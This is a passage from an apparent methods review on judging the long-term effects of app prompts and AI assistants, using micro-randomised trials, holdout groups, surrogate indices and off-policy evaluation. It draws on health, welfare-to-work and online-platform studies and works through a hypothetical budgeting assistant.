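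Early suggestions had larger estimated effects on step counts in the final week than later ones did. The first suggestion added an estimated 344 steps a day in week 6, and the effect fell by 3.4 steps with each later decision point, reaching zero around day 21. A more flexible curve peaked at the end of the first week and reached zero at about the end of the second. Qian proposes that early suggestions help people build momentum, and that by the later weeks some participants had formed the habit while others had stopped paying attention.

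The pattern is plausible, but the numbers are very uncertain, since the intervals for both the 344 steps and the decline include zero. The 344 also looks too large to take literally. In the earlier analysis, a suggestion at the start of the study added 167 steps in the next half hour, so an effect of 344 would mean adding twice as many every day five weeks later.

*Dynamic Causal Mediation Analysis for Intensive Longitudinal Data* (Qian, 2025) splits the distal effect into a part that runs through the next half hour's steps and a part that runs through anything else, such as greater motivation. For the first suggestion, the half-hour route accounts for 73 extra steps a day in week 6, with an interval from 26 to 120. The other routes account for 208, but the interval runs from −124 to 539. So there is reasonable evidence that early walks led to later walking, provided the suggestion didn't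 change anything else that affected both. There is much less evidence for an effect on people who didn't get up and walk.

Qian recommends an intensive start followed by lighter, well-timed suggestions. HeartSteps didn't test such a schedule, because its probabilities of sending suggestions stayed the same throughout. More suggestions in the first week could also make users feel burdened sooner. Since the suggestions continued through week 6, the final step counts include responses to new suggestions as well as any habit that would last without them.

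### Drink Less, from notifications to drinking

Bell and colleagues also compared whole notification policies. Besides the 350 users with random evening messages, 121 users got the usual message at 11 a.m. every day and 98 got none. The researchers counted someone as disengaged from the first of seven consecutive days without opening the app. The median time to disengagement was 11 days under both message policies and 7 days with no messages. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42).

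Bell and colleagues conclude that the messages did not prolong use, but their comparison cannot establish this. They had planned for 400 users in each of the two smaller groups, and the estimates, if anything, favour the messages. The result does not settle whether a large effect within the hour produces any effect over a month.

In any case, opening the app is only a means to drinking less. Oldham, Beard and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of a smartphone app (Drink Less) versus usual digital care*, randomly assigned 5,602 people who drank at risky levels to receive a link to either the app or the National Health Service's alcohol advice page. Six months later, about 80% of each group reported how much they were drinking. The researchers had to assume something about the rest:

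| Assumption about people who didn't answer | Extra reduction with the app, units a week | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| They were drinking as much as at the start (main analysis) | 0.98 | −0.70 to 2.67 |
| Their drinking can be estimated from their other data (multiple imputation) | 2.00 | 0.24 to 3.76 |

A British unit is 10 ml of pure alcohol, or about half a pint of ordinary beer. The larger figure, the only statistically significant one, comes from a secondary analysis that the researchers also planned in advance. That analysis is well justified, because response rates differed by education and income. But if the app cut everyone's drinking by 2 units, assuming no change in a fifth of people should lower the estimate only to about 1.6. With imputation, the app's estimated benefit therefore seems to be bigger among people who didn't answer than among those who did. The app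 may well help, but its effect could be anything from negligible to a few units a week.

In *Do engagement and behavioural mechanisms underpin the effectiveness of the Drink Less app?*, Garnett, Dinu and colleagues (2024) examined how the app might work. Half of the people offered the app used it on four days or fewer in six months, for ten minutes or less in total. Among people offered the app, the number of sessions, time spent, days of use and screens viewed did not explain why those who said they had used it drank less. Two self-reported behaviours, following the recommendation to use the tool and keeping track of drinks, each accounted for roughly a tenth of the app's estimated benefit.

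The trial did not randomise how much anyone used the app, so this analysis can't rule out a benefit from extra sessions. Self-reported use is also unreliable, since 78% of the app group said they had used it but the researchers could find downloads for only 67%. Still, none of the studies shows that the additional visits produced by a notification reduce drinking, so a developer who chose messages based on the 3.5-fold increase would be assuming that benefit.

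### Assigning people to whole policies

The most direct way to learn what months of prompts do is to assign people at random to different policies and keep them on those policies throughout. In the burden example, parallel groups that never got prompts, got them at random with probability 0.8, or got them at every other checkout would gain $0, $0.29 and $0.50 per checkout, respectively. These figures already include the effects of habituation and postponement. They also include the effect of people switching the assistant off, as long as the analysis keeps those people in their original group. The comparison doesn't show which prompts helped or harmed, so some trials combine it with micro-randomisation.

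One such trial is VALENTINE, a study of heart patients in rehabilitation programmes. In *A randomized trial of a mobile health intervention to augment cardiac rehabilitation*, Golbus, Gupta and colleagues (2023) gave 220 patients a smartwatch and assigned about half of them to an app with text messages for six months. Four times a day, the software randomly chose whether to send each patient in the app group a text encouraging light activity. Early in the programme, these texts raised steps in the next hour by 17% for Fitbit users. *Characteristics of Tailored Text Messages Associated With Increased Physical Activity* (2026) reports that the smaller gain for Apple Watch users fell just short of significance. After the first 30 days, the results differed by device.

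The main outcome was how far patients could walk in six minutes. The figures below compare the change in the app group with the change in the control group:

| | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Fitbit users | +66 metres (16 to 115) | −7 metres (−63 to 48) |
| Apple Watch users | −9 metres (−45 to 28) | +31 metres (−8 to 70) |

At six months the overall difference was not significant (p = 0.28). Chance could explain much of the pattern in both the Fitbit row, which looks like a benefit that wore off, and the Apple Watch row, which shows the opposite. Only 169 patients completed the walking test at both the start and the end, fewer than planned. The control group also had smartwatches, which may themselves encourage people to walk, so the trial tested only what the app and texts added.

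The hourly gains were also too small to show up in the six-month results by themselves. Fitbit users took about 7,000 steps a day, or roughly 440 per waking hour. A 17% increase is about 75 steps, and patients received fewer than one activity text a day on average, so the texts directly added around 1% to their daily steps. The interval for the six-month effect on Fitbit users' daily steps runs from a loss of about 2,200 to a gain of 290, so the trial could have missed this increase even if every text kept raising steps for an hour. For the programme to make a visible difference at six months, the texts would have to build a habit, or another part of the app would have to help.

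### Holdout groups

Companies can continue a comparison after launch by withholding the new feature from a small random group of users, known as a holdout group. Sigerson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook limited notifications to those it judged relevant. Users spent less time on Facebook at first, but after a year they were spending more than the control group. Facebook also removed some of the quality checks from its ranking of posts for a random group of users. After a month this group was more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active than other users.

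In both cases, an experiment of ordinary length would have led to the wrong decision, even for a company that cared only about activity. Activity also doesn't show whether people were better off, because spending more time on Facebook isn't necessarily good for them. Such reversals seem to be unusual. Most of the workshop's participants thought that early and late effects are normally in the same direction, and that published examples make reversals look more common than they are. But their experience comes mostly from comparing a business measure with a later version of the same measure. It may not apply to a half-hour delay at a checkout and a year's savings, which have much less in common.

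A holdout can be a small share of users if the service is large. Suppose annual savings vary between users with a standard deviation of $2,000, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a $50 effect. If nearly everyone else has the prompts, the holdout needs about 12,500 users, just over 1% of a service with a million. Keeping the holdout intact for a year is harder. Managers will want to give everyone a feature that looks successful, and withholding the prompts becomes harder to justify if the early evidence of benefit is strong. The rest of the product also keeps changing, so after a year the holdout measures the effect of prompts within a changing product.

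### Hybrid designs

Some support, such as calls from a human adviser, changes only every few weeks, while prompts can change daily. A sequential multiple assignment randomised trial (SMART) suits the slower decisions. It randomises people at the start and again some weeks later, often giving new options only to those who haven't responded to the first treatment. *Evaluating Time-Varying Treatment Effects in Hybrid SMART-MRT Designs* (Li, Nahum-Shani and Dempsey, 2026) shows how to analyse trials that combine a SMART with frequent micro-randomisation.

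One example is M-Bridge, a study of drinking among 591 first-year college students. Researchers randomly assigned students to receive an online programme either before the autumn term or during its first month. Students then reported their drinking every two weeks. Before each report, they received a reminder stressing either the benefit to themselves or the benefit to others, chosen at random each time. The 158 students who reported heavy drinking stopped getting these reminders. Researchers randomly assigned them to receive either an email listing sources of help or an invitation to talk to an online health coach.

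The combination can show whether one part of the support works better alongside another. For example, Li and colleagues ask which reminder works better for students assigned to the early programme and, if they drink heavily, the follow-up email. Comparing only students who were still getting reminders could mislead, because the programme's timing may have affected who drank heavily and therefore who kept getting them. Li and colleagues instead average over everyone assigned to a given strategy, including students who no longer receive reminders, much as Qian does with people who become unavailable.

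The developer of the budgeting assistant could first randomly assign each user a limit of two or ten prompts a week. After three months, the developer could randomly assign users who ignore most prompts to receive either fewer prompts or a call from an adviser. Within those limits, the assistant would still choose at random whether to prompt at each checkout. The developer could then test whether a prompt works better when prompts are rare, and compare a year's savings under the two limits.

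Li and colleagues developed their method for outcomes soon after each prompt, such as drinking over the previous two weeks, and left end-of-study outcomes for later work. M-Bridge also never randomised participants between a reminder and no reminder, so it can't show whether either reminder was worth sending.

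## Short-term measures as substitutes for late outcomes

A developer who wants to know whether late-night prompts raise a year's savings can wait a year or look for an early measure to use in place of the final savings. Statisticians call such a measure a surrogate. For example, doctors treat blood pressure as a surrogate for future strokes. For the budgeting assistant, one candidate is the number of times a user checks the budget in the first week.

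### Correlates, mediators and surrogates

A correlate of savings is anything that tends to be higher among people who save more. Budget checks could be a correlate only because organised people do both, in which case getting a disorganised person to check more often would not help them save. Fleming and Powers (2012), in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, give a medical example. Pregnant women with HIV who have more CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are less likely to infect their babies. But the amount of virus in the mother's blood influences both her CD4 count and the risk of infection, so a drug that raised the count late in pregnancy without reducing the virus would not protect the baby.

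A mediator lies on the causal path between the intervention and the outcome. If a prompt leads a user to check the budget, and checking leads them to cancel a subscription, then checking is a mediator. Checking may account for only part of the prompt's effect, whereas a surrogate in the strict sense has to account for all of it, including any harm the prompt does through another path.

The statistician Ross Prentice put this requirement into a formal criterion in 1989. As *Informed decision‐making*, a review of methods for evaluating surrogates, explains, Prentice wanted a test for an effect on the surrogate to be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome as well. The main condition is that once we know the surrogate, knowing whether the person had the intervention tells us nothing more about the outcome. For average savings, this means that

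E[savings | checks, prompts] = E[savings | checks, no prompts]

Among users who check their budget four times, those with prompts and those without must go on to save the same amount on average.

A short-term measure can correlate strongly with the late outcome in both arms of a trial even when this condition fails. Fleming and Powers describe a trial that compared high and standard doses of a drug in 1,233 patients with kidney failure. The drug raises hematocrit, the share of blood made up of red cells. Under both doses, patients with a higher hematocrit were less likely to die. Across the whole trial, the risk of death was 30% lower for each 10-point rise in hematocrit. The high dose raised hematocrit, but it also increased the rate of death or heart attack by 30%, partly because it made blood clots more likely, a harm that hematocrit didn't capture.

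### The surrogate index

One early measure will rarely carry the whole effect of an intervention, but several together might. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine them into a single prediction. Their method needs a trial that recorded the early measures and an older dataset that recorded both the early measures and the late outcome. It has three steps:

1. In the older data, fit an equation that predicts the late outcome from the early measures and from people's characteristics beforehand.
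2. Use the equation to predict the late outcome of each person in the trial.
3. Subtract the average prediction in the control group from the average prediction in the treatment group.

Suppose that in older records, a year's savings rise by $20 for each extra budget check in the first month and by $6 for each extra dollar saved in that month. If prompts add one check and $5 of savings in the first month, the index predicts that they will add $20 + $30 = $50 to the year's savings.

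The method rests on three assumptions. First, the two trial groups must not differ systematically before the intervention, which random assignment ensures. Second, the early measures must satisfy Prentice's criterion, which Athey and colleagues call surrogacy. In practice, this requires that the intervention affect the late outcome only through the early measures, and that no unmeasured factor, such as motivation, influence both the measures and the outcome. The third assumption, which they call comparability, is that the relationship between the early measures and the outcome in the older data still holds among the people in the trial. Researchers cannot detect violations of these assumptions from the two datasets, because neither contains both the intervention and the late outcome.

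### Nine years of job-training results in eighteen months

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside County, researchers had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, then tracked them for nine years. Over that period, the programme raised the employment rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points and earnings by an average of $249 a quarter.

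Athey and colleagues then set the late Riverside results aside and tried to recover them. For the older data, they used 13,725 people from three other Californian sites, ignoring who had been in the programme there. The early measures were employment, earnings and welfare receipt. The table compares the index with the simpler approach of assuming that the effect on employment so far will last:

| Quarters of early data | Index's estimate of nine-year effect | Effect on employment so far |
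|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 3 | 4.2 points | 10.4 points |
| 6 | 6.1 points | 11.7 points |
| 12 | 6.5 points | 10.8 points |

The true figure was 6.4. With six quarters of data, the index came close, while the simple approach gave almost double that figure because the programme's effect faded. For earnings, the index gave $239 and the simple approach $327. The index's standard error was also 35% smaller than that of an estimate based on the real outcomes, because a prediction leaves out much of the random variation in people's later lives.

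Because the late outcomes had been observed, the researchers could also test the assumptions. With only one quarter of early data, being in the programme still predicted 5.2 points of extra employment among people with the same early measures, so one quarter of data missed most of the effect. With six quarters, the figure was 0.4 points and no longer detectable. The comparability assumption did not hold, since later employment was about 1 point lower in Riverside than among people elsewhere with the same early record. The index still worked, probably because a uniform gap shifts the predictions for both trial groups equally and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. A gap that varied with the early measures would not cancel out.

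The result is encouraging, but someone running the index in 1990 would not have known that six quarters were enough and three were not. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same six quarters of data were compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. The estimate therefore depended heavily on the assumption, and only the nine-year follow-up showed that the assumption was reasonable. Athey and colleagues propose building a public library of indices that have matched late results in several studies. That would help, because an accurate prediction in one trial does not imply accurate predictions in others (*Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices*, 2025).

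### How an index gets the sign wrong

Suppose that in older records, each extra budget check in the first week is associated with $2 more in weekly savings a year later. A trial finds that prompts add one check, so the index predicts a $2 gain in weekly savings. But the prompts also annoy users, who start ignoring the assistant's reminders about bills and pay $3 a week in late fees. The true effect on weekly savings is $2 − $3 = −$1.

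This is an example of the surrogate paradox. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, gave that name to cases where an intervention improves the surrogate and improving the surrogate improves the outcome, but the intervention makes the outcome worse. They showed that it can happen even with surrogates that meet several strict statistical definitions. According to the summary of this research in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026), VanderWeele showed in 2013 that a positive association between surrogate and outcome doesn't generally guarantee that an intervention's effects on the two have the same sign.

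An unmeasured common cause can bias the index even when prompts have no side effects. Suppose the older records show $2 more in savings per check, but only $1 comes from the check itself and the other $1 reflects the greater motivation of people who check often. If prompts add one check for everyone, savings rise by $1, half of what the index predicts. Prentice's criterion fails here even though the prompts work entirely through checks. Among users who checked four times, those with prompts would have checked only three times on their own, so they are less motivated and save $1 less than those without prompts. If checks added nothing to savings and annoyance at the prompts reduced savings even slightly, the index would predict a gain when the result was a loss.

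The paradox can also arise because the intervention changes the surrogate in the wrong people. In this invented case, prompts affect savings only through checks:

| | Users who relax when they see their balance (half) | Users who plan around it (half) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of prompts on checks | +2 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Effect of one check on savings | −$1 | +$3 | +$1 |
| Effect of prompts on savings | −$2 | −$3 | −$2.50 |

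Prompts increase checks on average, and checks increase savings on average, but the prompts reduce savings among both planners and non-planners. Planners find the prompts irritating and open the app less, while non-planners check more often, feel reassured and spend more.

### The heart drugs that suppressed the warning sign

The best-known failure of a surrogate comes from cardiology. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. According to Fleming and Powers, more than a quarter of a million Americans a year were receiving encainide or flecainide, two drugs that could suppress these beats. Before the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, nobody had established whether suppressing the beats saved lives.

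The trial first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients and monitored their hearts. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%), and the trial randomly assigned only these patients to continue the drug or take a placebo. The *Preliminary report* (1989) covers an average of ten months of follow-up. Of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, 56 died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking the matching placebos (3.0%). The researchers stopped that part of the trial.

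The drugs had already reduced irregular heartbeats in everyone who entered the randomised comparison, so they did have the desired effect on the surrogate. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) reports in its final analysis that 43 patients on the drugs died of an abnormal heart rhythm, against 16 on placebo. The extra deaths did not come only from an unrelated side effect, and the researchers could not explain why the drugs made fatal rhythms more common. A plausible mechanism is therefore weak evidence that a surrogate is safe to rely on.

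### What online services have learned

Large online services can check their surrogates far more often than medical researchers can, because they run thousands of randomised experiments a year. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used 200 experiments at Netflix that tested 1,098 changes to its personalisation algorithms in total. They built an index from the first 14 days of a measure and compared its results with that measure's average over 63 days.

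The index and the 63-day results agreed about 95% of the time on whether a change had a significant effect. High agreement was easier to reach because most changes had none, so the results for successful changes are more informative. Of the changes that the index would have led Netflix to launch, 79% proved significantly beneficial at 63 days and none proved significantly harmful. The index identified 65% of all the significantly beneficial changes. The researchers calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more experiments to make up for the successes it missed, which is worthwhile if each experiment takes two weeks instead of nine.

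This is strong evidence, but the problem was fairly easy because the late outcome was only two months away, it was the same measure as the early one, and the first 14 days made up more than a fifth of it.

Participants in the industry workshop that Sigerson and colleagues report reached a similar view. They found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, an early measurement of the outcome itself, but expected it to do badly when the outcome is rare, such as booking a holiday, or the product is new. Both conditions often apply to an assistant that helps with personal decisions.

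Reversals also tend to occur when a service changes the quality of what it offers. When YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but exceeded the comparison group's after three months. Bing deliberately made its search results worse for some users. At first they had to search more to complete the same task, and then they gradually came back less often, so a count of searches in the first week would have made the worse search engine look better.

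The workshop's participants preferred to learn the link between early and late measures from past experiments, because in ordinary user records, people with more free time are more active both now and later. In a 21-month experiment on advertising at Pandora, methods that relied on such records often gave biased estimates of long-term effects, sometimes with the wrong sign.

Even a collection of experiments can produce a false link between early and late measures. If chance puts slightly keener users in one group, that group will look better on both measures even if the change being tested did nothing. Across hundreds of experiments with small effects, these chance differences add up to a convincing correlation. One solution is to randomly split each experiment's users in two, measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other, and check whether the early effect still predicts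 the late one.

*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix chose a measure by comparing candidates on 123 earlier tests, selected because they resembled the tests it planned to run. Netflix adopted the better measure and has since calculated it for 257 tests. Sigerson and colleagues caution that such a measure works only for similar experiments. A measure learned from changes to notifications could be very misleading about changes to ranking.

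### Newer checks and their blind spots

Users usually join a trial over weeks or months, so some reach the late outcome before others. *Prediction-powered inference* is a method that uses those early finishers to correct the index:

corrected effect = actual effect among finishers + λ × (predicted effect among everyone − predicted effect among finishers)

The number λ is larger when the predictions are more useful. Suppose λ is 1, and the prompts raised a year's savings by $30 among finishers. The index had predicted an increase of $50 for finishers and predicts $45 for all users. The corrected estimate for all users is $30 + ($45 − $50) = $25. If the index is $20 too high for everyone, the error appears in both predictions and cancels. The correction requires finishers to be typical of all users, but the first people to sign up for a budgeting assistant may be unusually keen.

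When the index and the corrected estimate disagree, the surrogate may be at fault, so the gap between them can serve as a test. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, found that this test often misses errors large enough to matter. In data from an email marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, the index was off by 24.9%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the correct value only 7.2% of the time, yet the test detected a problem in just 11% of repetitions. It did detect a similar problem in an advertising dataset with 14 million users, but few assistants will have a trial of that size. Chen recommends reporting the corrected estimate as the main result and not taking a passed test as a guarantee that the surrogate is sound. The corrected estimate is itself less reliable when outcomes are rare. In a sample of 30,000 users who seldom bought anything, its 95% intervals contained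 the correct value only 85% of the time.

If nobody in the new trial has reached the late outcome, researchers can instead ask how different the new situation would have to be for the surrogate to mislead them. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) starts from one completed study, allows the link between surrogate and outcome to vary around what that study found, and calculates how often the intervention would be harmful. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, extend the method to several completed studies and apply it to schizophrenia trials. The result is a probability of the surrogate paradox, which is more useful to a decision-maker than a pass or fail. But that probability depends on how much variation the researchers allow, and past studies of one kind of intervention provide little evidence about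 how a very different one would behave.

These checks come from medicine, shopping and entertainment. Sigerson and colleagues suggest that a similar problem may arise when a company adjusts a chatbot's model or instructions, but they offer no chatbot experiments that link early measures to late ones. For now, a developer who uses a surrogate for an assistant's effect on personal decisions is relying mostly on evidence from other fields.

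### Choosing a surrogate for personal decisions

It can take a lot of evidence to establish that a surrogate is trustworthy, as it did for blood pressure. In 2005, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration considered trials involving about 500,000 patients. As Fleming and Powers recount, the analysis treated each class of drug separately, in case the classes had different side effects. Lower blood pressure predicted reductions in strokes very well, in heart attacks less well, and in heart failure poorly. Similarly, a measure that predicts savings may not predict whether users feel less anxious about money.

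No budgeting assistant will have evidence on that scale, but some surrogates are still better than others. Total savings across all accounts after three months are better than budget checks, because they are an early measure of the outcome itself and count purchases that users merely postponed. Opening an app is a weak surrogate, as it was in the Drink Less studies, where extra visits were not shown to reduce drinking. Bank records are better than what users report. A measure that the assistant can raise directly, such as taps on its own messages, is worse than one it can affect only by changing what the user does. Training the assistant to raise the measure makes this problem worse.

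Adding measures of likely side effects also helps. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who uses clicks to predict purchases. The prediction may work for informative advertisements, where people click because they want the product, and fail for clickbait. Also recording how long people spend on the website would reveal much of the difference. A budgeting assistant's developer could similarly track late fees, new borrowing and how many users turn prompts off. In the example where annoyance cost users $3 a week, late fees in the first two months might have revealed the problem. These added measures protect only against harms that somebody thought to measure and that appear early.

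The clickbait example also shows why a surrogate that works for one assistant may fail for the next. Both assistants may improve the surrogate, but whether it remains a good guide depends on whether they work in the same way. Cholesterol, for example, had been a good guide to the benefits of statins. Torcetrapib, a later drug of a different kind, also improved cholesterol, but researchers ended its trial early because more patients were dying, possibly because the drug raised blood pressure by a separate route.

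Suppose the first assistant shows users their savings goal, and they check their budget because they have started to plan. A second assistant sends an alert that opens the budget whenever the user taps to dismiss it. Checks rise even more, but not because users are planning, so the old figure of $2 per check no longer applies.

An index can also miss a benefit. A third assistant, an agent with access to the user's accounts, automatically moves $5 a week into savings. Users then have less reason to look at their budget, so they check it one time fewer. If that costs them $2 a week, they are still $3 a week better off, but an index based on checks predicts a loss of $2. The developer of such an agent would need to measure savings directly in at least one long trial before trusting any index learned from assistants that only give advice.

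## Estimating a new policy from recorded data

Testing a new prompting rule in a trial takes time and exposes some users to a rule that may work badly. The developer of the budgeting assistant already has a log of what the assistant did at each checkout under its current rule and what the user did next. Off-policy evaluation uses such a log to estimate how well a different policy would do. The log doesn't record what each user would have done if the assistant had acted differently, so the method estimates this from other entries.

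Suppose the old policy prompts the user with probability 0.2 at every late-night checkout. A success means the user delays the purchase by at least 30 minutes, which happens 30% of the time with a prompt and 20% of the time without one. The value of a policy is its average success rate, so the old policy has a value of 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.22. A new policy that prompts with probability 0.8 would have a value of 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.28.

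This sum is easy because all the checkouts are alike. In a real log, the probability of a prompt may depend on the hour, the basket and the user's history, and few entries share the same combination. The developer then needs a formula that works on one entry at a time.

### Reweighting the log

Inverse propensity weighting works like the weighting in a micro-randomised trial, with the new policy's probability in place of the reference probability:

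wᵢ = new policy's probability of the logged action ÷ old policy's probability of it

estimated value = (1/n) × Σ wᵢYᵢ

Here Yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of entries. In the example, a prompted checkout has a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 and a silent one has a weight of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. In a log of 1,000 checkouts, about 200 are prompted and 800 are silent. If 60 of the prompted checkouts and 160 of the silent ones are successes, the estimate is (60 × 4 + 160 × 0.25) ÷ 1,000 = 0.28.

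Chance may produce 220 prompts instead of 200. With the same success rates, the formula then gives 0.303, simply because more entries than expected have the large weight. The self-normalised form divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

estimated value = Σ wᵢYᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

With 220 prompts, this gives 0.282. This method is slightly biased in small samples, but its estimates usually vary less than the plain formula's, and it can't produce a success rate above 100%, as that formula sometimes does.

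Weighting makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 logged checkouts, the typical error of the plain estimate is about 3 percentage points, twice what it would be if the new policy had run at 1,000 checkouts.

### Correcting a forecast

Another approach is to fit a model that forecasts the outcome of each action in each situation, and then average the forecasts over the actions the new policy would take. The result is only as good as the model. The doubly robust estimator starts from the forecasts and uses the weights to correct them:

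estimated value = (1/n) × Σ [ forecast under the new policyᵢ + wᵢ × (Yᵢ − forecast for the logged actionᵢ) ]

Suppose the model wrongly forecasts a 40% success rate with a prompt, and correctly forecasts 20% without one. On its own it puts the new policy's value at 0.36. But the 200 logged prompts succeeded 10 points less often than the model forecast, and each has a weight of 4, so the correction is −0.08 and the estimate returns to 0.28. If the model is right and the weights are wrong, the forecast errors average zero for each action, and multiplying zero by the wrong weight does no harm. The table also covers a developer who wrongly believes that the old policy prompted 40% of the time:

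| | Inverse propensity | Self-normalised | Forecasts alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Wrong forecasts | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Wrong propensities | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Both wrong | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

The doubly robust estimate is therefore right, apart from chance error, if either the forecasts or the propensities are right. When both are wrong, it can be wrong too, and in the last row it is less accurate than the self-normalised estimate.

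### Ten linked decisions

All these calculations assume that a prompt works equally well no matter how many the user has already seen. But users under the new policy would see four times as many, and some would stop noticing them. To allow for that, the developer has to treat a user's whole sequence of checkouts as one unit and multiply together the weights of the checkouts in it. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) extended the doubly robust estimator to such sequences.

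Multiplying the weights makes the estimate much less precise. A standard measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σ wᵢ)² ÷ Σ wᵢ², which is roughly the number of equally weighted entries that would be as informative. For single checkouts, the average squared weight is 0.2 × 4² + 0.8 × 0.25² = 3.25, so 1,000 entries have an effective sample size of about 308. For ten linked checkouts, the average squared weight is 3.25¹⁰, or about 131,000, so a log of a million users with ten checkouts each has an effective sample size of about eight users.

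The two policies produce very different histories. Under the new policy, 68% of users would get at least eight prompts in ten checkouts, but only about one user in 13,000 did under the old one. Nearly all the evidence in the log about how users would fare under the new policy comes from those few people.

A developer can recover some precision by assuming that effects fade quickly. If a prompt affects only the checkout where it appears and the next one, the weights need to cover only two decisions at a time, and the effective sample is about one in 11. But this assumption rules out slow habituation, which may be what worries the developer.

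### What the log must contain

The software needs to record the probability of each action when it chooses, because estimating that probability later can produce the wrong weights. It also needs to choose with some randomness in every situation where the new policy might act differently. If the old policy never prompted after midnight, the log contains no data on the effect of prompting then.

The plain formula still gives a number in that case. Suppose half of all checkouts happen after midnight, with the same success rates as before. The formula leaves out the successes that midnight prompts would have produced, so it estimates the new policy's value as 0.16 instead of 0.28. Averaging the weights is a useful check, because the result should be close to 1 and here it is 0.6.

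Finally, the log must record everything that influences both the action and the outcome. If careful savers tend to choose a strict mode that prompts more often, and the log doesn't record how careful each user is, self-selection will bias the estimate. Micro-randomised trials meet these requirements by design, so their logs are well suited to off-policy evaluation.

### Why free text is harder

An assistant built on a language model writes a reply rather than choosing between a prompt and silence. In principle, the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. If each word reduced the effective sample size by 5%, a 100-word reply would leave 0.6% of it.

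In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested these methods on 4,961 questions that people had put to chatbots. They logged replies from one language model and tried to predict the quality of four other configurations. One was a copy of the logged model with the same instructions, so its effective sample size should have been close to 100% of the actual sample. It was 26%, which suggests that the recorded probabilities were unreliable. For the three configurations that differed from the logged model, it was below 1%. Self-normalised weighting ranked pairs of configurations correctly only 38% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

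Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size above 80%, but the rankings were still no better than chance. The logged model had rarely written the kind of reply that the others typically wrote, and adjusting the weights can't add replies that are missing from the log. So a high effective sample size doesn't prove that a log covers the new policy. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) states that any reply the new policy might give must have had some chance of appearing under the old one.

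Generating new replies to the logged questions worked much better. Landesberg and Narayan had a cheap language model score the new replies, adjusted its scores to match those of a stronger model on a small sample, and got 94% of pairs in the right order. But the test also used the stronger model's scores as the truth, and no user had read or acted on the new replies. For a personal decision, such a score is a surrogate, and like any other surrogate it needs evidence that it predicts what happens to people.

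*OTROPE* (2026) instead compares replies by meaning, so that a logged reply can stand in for a new one with different wording. This increases the overlap but assumes that replies with similar meanings have similar effects, which may not hold for "You could wait until Friday" and "You should wait until Friday".

Hidden causes are also likely when people choose which model to use. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, give the example of a reader who likes concise summaries, picks a model known for them and rates it highly. They propose a small experiment that assigns models at random to learn how people score different outputs. The developer can then rerun each model on stored requests and apply that scoring rule to the outputs. The large log can only make the estimate more precise. The proof covers single exchanges, and its assumptions generally fail in longer conversations,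 where the user's unrecorded state can influence later replies.

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by leaving the model that writes the replies unchanged and evaluating only a small choice about the reply, such as whether to mention the savings goal.

### A health coach with seven users

In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) took this approach with a coach that could read people's health data. Seven students talked to it over several days and rated 280 of its replies from one to five stars. The researchers reduced each reply to two choices: which tool to use, if any (web search, computer code or email), and whether to be concise or detailed. The system hadn't recorded the probabilities of these choices, so the researchers estimated the probabilities afterwards.

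Always using a tool had the highest estimated value of four policies on a combined score of satisfaction, tool success and engagement. Its value was 0.304 (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.524), compared with 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) for never using one. But for users with low health literacy and high self-efficacy (confidence in their own ability to cope), always using tools lowered satisfaction by an estimated 1.4 standard deviations compared with never using them, and it also lowered the score for tools and engagement.

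A study with seven users can establish very little. The researchers divided them into four groups by literacy and self-efficacy, so at least one group had a single member, and an apparent effect on a type of person may only reflect one student's taste. The intervals for the two policies overlap, and they come from resampling conversations rather than people, so they don't show how much the results would change with seven different students. The reconstructed probabilities of tool use were off by about 16 percentage points on average, which could bias the weights.

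Which policy scored best overall depended on how the researchers combined the parts of the score. Always using tools came last when the score was the unweighted sum of tool success and engagement. The study is better read as a demonstration that developers can look for harm to subgroups before changing a policy. Its finding about literacy and self-efficacy is a hypothesis for a larger trial to test.

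### Designing the log

The developer can avoid some of these problems by planning the log in advance. If the budgeting assistant had prompted half the time instead of a fifth of the time, ten linked checkouts would have cut the effective sample to 1/22 of its actual size instead of 1/131,000.

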